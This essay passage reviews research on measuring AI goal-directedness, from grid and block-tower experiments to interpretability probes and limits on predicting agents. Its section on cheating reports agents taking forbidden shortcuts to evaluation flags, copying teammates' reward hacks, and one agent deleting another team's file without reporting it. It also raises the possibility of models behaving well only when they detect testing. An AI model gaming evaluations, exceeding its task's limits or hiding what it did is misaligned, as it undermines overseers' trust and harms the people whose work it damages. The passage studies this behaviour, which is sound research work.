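The last row is correct, though it may look like a mistake. A system that picks the late train nine times out of ten is just as unlikely to be choosing at random, and the goal predicts its choices just as well once β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when performance is worse than random.

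They tried the measure on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. The more of its moves they replaced with random ones, the closer its score came to 0. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent was still acting optimally. Many ways of moving will reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

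A thermostat can get the maximum score on this measure, which is 0.69 nats per reading. It does so if it turns the heating on whenever the room is below 20°C and off whenever the room is above 20°C, because every action then serves the goal of keeping the room at 20°C. Scores add up over decisions, so 100 readings would give 69 nats. A booking system that makes a single choice among three trains can score at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats, even if it picks the right one.

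The score measures how much evidence there is that a system's choices depend on a goal, so a thermostat rightly scores high. It doesn't measure how many kinds of obstacle the system can get round. Varying the route to the goal tests for that, and a thermostat fails because it keeps signalling for heat even when the boiler is broken.

The measure also deals with the broken calculator, which maximises a score made up to fit whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system without randomness gets a perfect score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs. They therefore recommend measuring goals that concern something other than the system's outputs, such as where the traveller ends up, and think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect.

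A system with a strong goal can still get a low score if we measure the wrong outcome. A booking system that chose flights only by legroom might look almost random to someone who recorded only prices and arrival times. The score also describes only the conditions we test, so if the coin never moves during testing, we can't use the score to distinguish the agent that seeks the coin from the one that runs to the right.

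### Comparing performance with ability

A low score might also mean that the system was incompetent. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this ambiguity by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (achievable performance − random performance),

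where achievable performance is what the model would manage if it made full use of its abilities. A result of 1 means that it used them fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In the simplest task, a model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy, with a typical error of about 1 cm for a 10 cm block. Averaging four measurements halves the typical error, so a model pursuing the goal of building the tallest tower has good reason to measure more than once.

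To find out what each model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first gave it only the task of estimating a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder averages 17 cm and the model itself averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then

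(16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75.

A model that was bad at measuring could still score 1 if it did its best with poor estimates.

In another task, the models had to divide blocks of known heights into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they had to build the towers while the software occasionally replaced a move with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these difficulties with unknown heights.

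Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They fell short mainly when they had to gather information, and the shortfall was too small to be certain of. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them, which made its tower worse.

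Goal-directedness in this sense differed from skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the only task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the tower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar, except for the Gemini models, when a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the models could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not nearly to the level its abilities allowed.

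The method assumes that the model can work out how the smaller tasks fit together. Otherwise, a failure to plan would look like indifference to the goal. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always took the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method also assumes that models try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one.

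Even if both assumptions hold, a score below 1 doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, and a model that had learned to do so would take fewer measurements. Their formula measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal it was given, so a low score could mean that it was also pursuing another. The results also come from models more than a year and a half old. The researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

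### Finding a way through a grid

The most thorough test of a single model examines both what the model does and what happens inside it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI reasoning model with public weights. They gave it a text map of a square grid showing walls, its position and a goal square, and it moved up, down, left or right, one step at a time.

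The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open spaces to mazes. Arghal and colleagues used a standard search program to work out which moves lay on a shortest path, then compared the model's moves with these. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. All of its moves were optimal on open grids, compared with 66.6% in mazes. We would expect a system to do better on easier grids if it was trying to reach the goal but had limited ability, but not if it was indifferent to the goal.

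Arghal and colleagues varied the route by rotating the grids, reflecting them, flipping them along a diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a grid harder, but each would stop a habit such as usually moving right from working. The agent that ran to the right would have failed many of these tests. They found no statistically significant difference in the model's performance.

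They then tested the model on grids where a locked door blocked the way and it had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in 100% of its attempts, but that result would also fit a model that collected keys for their own sake. So in another set of grids they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time but picked up the key in only 17% of attempts. Most of its key collecting had therefore been a means of reaching the goal.

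However, 75% of the model's unnecessary moves on the grids with a useless key took it towards the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, and reached the goal slightly less often than on identical grids without a key (71.4% compared with 75.5%). The goal in the prompt explains most of what the model did, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had also learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully override this association.

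#### Maps and plans inside the model

A model might make a wrong move because it has misread the grid, rather than because it isn't pursuing the goal. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best probe, a small neural network, identified 75.7% of the squares on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a simple weighted sum. The resulting maps usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but often put walls in the wrong place.

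The researchers then worked out the best moves on these blurred maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe had recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. On an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves bring the model closer, so a random move has a 50% chance of being right on a given map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the recovered maps did (about 87% of moves versus 82.5%). The maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as right.

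Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It identified the first move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Longer plans were easier to predict before the reasoning, when the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do this about 0.1% of the time, but a probe could also beat random guessing just by learning that paths often continue in a straight line. These results suggest that the model starts with a rough plan and then concentrates on the next step.

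The weakest part of the study is the evidence that the model *uses* these maps and plans. In the Othello experiments, editing that model's internal board changed its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced their model's activations with ones from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Its choices changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing them at a single layer had no effect at the positions where the probes had found the maps. The maps may be copies of information that the model actually uses elsewhere. The behavioural evidence for a goal is therefore stronger than the evidence about how the model represents it.

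### Choosing the rhyme before the line

An experiment on rhyming provides better evidence that an internal plan can control what a model writes. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic changed the activations for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it wrote a line of verse that otherwise ended in "rabbit". The model ended the line with "habit" when they suppressed these activations, and with "green" when they added activations for "green".

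These interventions vary the goal and leave everything else the same. Changing the planned word also changed the words the model wrote leading up to it. That should not have happened if the model had chosen each word only to fit the words before it and found a rhyme at the last moment. The model selected the earlier words partly for what they would make possible later. Arghal and colleagues cite several other studies in which models settled on later output before writing what came in between.

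A rhyme is a small goal. It lasts for one line, and the outcome is a word in the model's own text. The experiment shows that a system that outputs one token at a time can aim at something beyond the next token. It doesn't show that the model has a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next, or that it would overcome obstacles to finish the poem.

### What a cheating agent is aiming at

In the grid experiments, researchers chose the goal and could design cases where a rival explanation predicted different behaviour. It is much harder to identify the goal behind behaviour that nobody asked for, of which cheating is the most studied example.

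The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the two highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

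It is tempting to conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash wants a high score and GPT-6.2 Astra wants to do the job. But consider one case of cheating, which Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. There are at least three explanations:

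- It was pursuing the task as worded, and freeing space was all that mattered.
- It was pursuing a high score, and expected the deletion to earn one.
- It was imitating a familiar pattern, since people who clear a disk often delete the largest file first.

All three predict the same deletion, so counting how often it happens can't tell us which is right. To separate them, we would have to change the situation so that they predict different things:

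| Explanation | Deleting the file frees space but can't raise the score | Deleting the file raises the score but frees no space |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the task as worded | Deletes it | Leaves it |
| Pursues the score | Leaves it | Deletes it |
| Imitates a pattern | Deletes it | Deletes it |

This would work only if the agent knew about the change. An agent that didn't realise deleting the file would free no space might delete it under any of the three explanations.

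A low rate of cheating is just as ambiguous, because an agent that never cheats might care about the other team's work, expect the scorer to penalise cheating, or have learned to avoid actions that look like the cheating its developers penalised. These agents could behave differently when nobody is checking or when an unfamiliar way to cheat comes up.

Cheating on a test is evidence that a model has goal-directedness of some kind. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. GPT-5.4 did this in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The goal in these tests was to find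 a hidden piece of text called a flag. An agent that finds the flag by a forbidden route has certainly pursued it, but the institute's definition doesn't settle whether it did so because the prompt asked for the flag or because flags earned rewards in training.

#### Evidence of imitation

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) does vary conditions relevant to these explanations. It tested more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

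An agent that cared only about getting its work accepted would also copy a successful cheat. So Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, from accepted to rejected. Most agents still copied it, which is hard to explain if they cared only about acceptance. This suggests that just seeing the cheat made them more likely to repeat it.

Acceptance still made some difference, since nearly every agent copied a cheat that had been accepted. Some agents may also have repeated a rejected cheat in case it was accepted the second time. Copying can't explain everything, because when agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. They must have carried over something more general than one particular solution. Imitation and the pursuit of acceptance probably both contributed, in proportions that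 vary with the situation.

Højmark and colleagues test more directly whether a model pursues reward, by giving it contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards. For example, one copy of a model might believe that graders reward short reports, and another that they reward long ones. If each copy responds to the same request by writing the kind of report it believes graders reward, the expected reward explains the difference better than the task does. This applies the third step of the procedure to a goal that nobody put in the prompt.

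### How far behaviour can take us

Even a perfect record of a system's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under assumptions that make prediction easier than usual: the observer knows the system's goal, the system always chooses the action it expects to serve that goal best, and its expectations are correct in the conditions where the observer has watched it.

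In their example, an AI system chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects the disease. Suppose 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Half of these patients recover with treatment A, and all of them recover with treatment B. Across all patients, 40% recover with A and 60% with B, so the system chooses B.

Now the hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. It seems obvious that the system will still choose B, since B did better among patients with good blood pressure. But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment once a drug had changed their blood pressure. They may differ from the first group in other ways, such as fitness. All of them might recover or none of them might, so the possible recovery rates are:

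| Treatment | Recoveries already observed | Lowest possible rate with the drug | Highest possible rate with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half of 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | All of 40% | 40% | 100% |

The ranges overlap. The system would switch to A if it believed that A would now help 80% and B only 40%, but it would keep choosing B if it believed that A would help 20% and B 80%. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell which choice the system will make.

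The system's behaviour is even harder to predict if its goal might differ slightly from the one we are measuring. In the example, the system could consider B at most 40 percentage points worse than A. Suppose that the system pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when the official measure says a patient is healthy. Bellot and colleagues can then guarantee only that the gap is at most 64 points. If we know nothing about how the two notions are related, past behaviour places no limit on what the system might prefer.

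Behaviour can still be informative. Bellot and colleagues also show that watching a system in several different environments can narrow the possibilities, sometimes enough to rule out an action. In the medical case, a trial of both treatments with the second drug would provide the missing information. Varying the route helps for the same reason, and ten bookings in which something important has changed may be more informative than a thousand from similar timetables.

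If a system can tell when someone is testing it, it could behave well during the tests to serve some other goal, a problem that Arghal and colleagues mention. This is one reason to examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, although the grid study shows how hard it is to connect what a probe finds to what the model does.

### Whether there is a fact to measure

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system has a definite goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On their view, a score measures how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself.

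Their main argument concerns how finely we specify a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want it now or be content to store it for later. We can always add another condition to a goal's description, and the mouse's behaviour so far will often fit both versions. Similarly, if the booking system has always bought the cheapest punctual ticket, its goal could equally be to buy the cheapest punctual ticket *that allows refunds*, provided that every ticket it bought happened to allow them.

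The result also depends heavily on how we set up the measurement. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random serves the goal of getting cheese as well as any other behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues give every mouse in that maze a score of 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score there. We therefore can't tell from a score of 0 whether a mouse would have gone for cheese if there had been any. With two mice, one that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing to mislead its rival, or may have a poor sense of smell. To decide which, we would have to model what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

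Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then used classifiers to try to identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because the classifiers were given the raw weights of separately trained networks. Arghal and colleagues instead studied one network's activations as it worked, and could roughly locate the square it was heading for.

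The argument about fine-grained goals is correct, but it doesn't make attributing goals arbitrary. If two descriptions of a goal differ in practice, they predict different behaviour in some case, and we can test that case. To find out whether the booking system's goal includes getting refundable tickets, we can offer it a cheaper ticket that can't be refunded. There will always be some descriptions we haven't told apart, but this is also true of a human clerk, and the clerk's employer still has good reason to say that the clerk was trying to get people to York on time.

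Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. For the booking system, that means reporting which goal we tested, which rival goals we ruled out, and how we changed the timetable and the instructions. If the system still bought the cheapest ticket that met the deadline when trains sold out, lists were reordered and deadlines changed, it has shown that it pursues that goal under those changes. But if every ticket in the tests was refundable, we still don't know what it would do with a non-refundable one.
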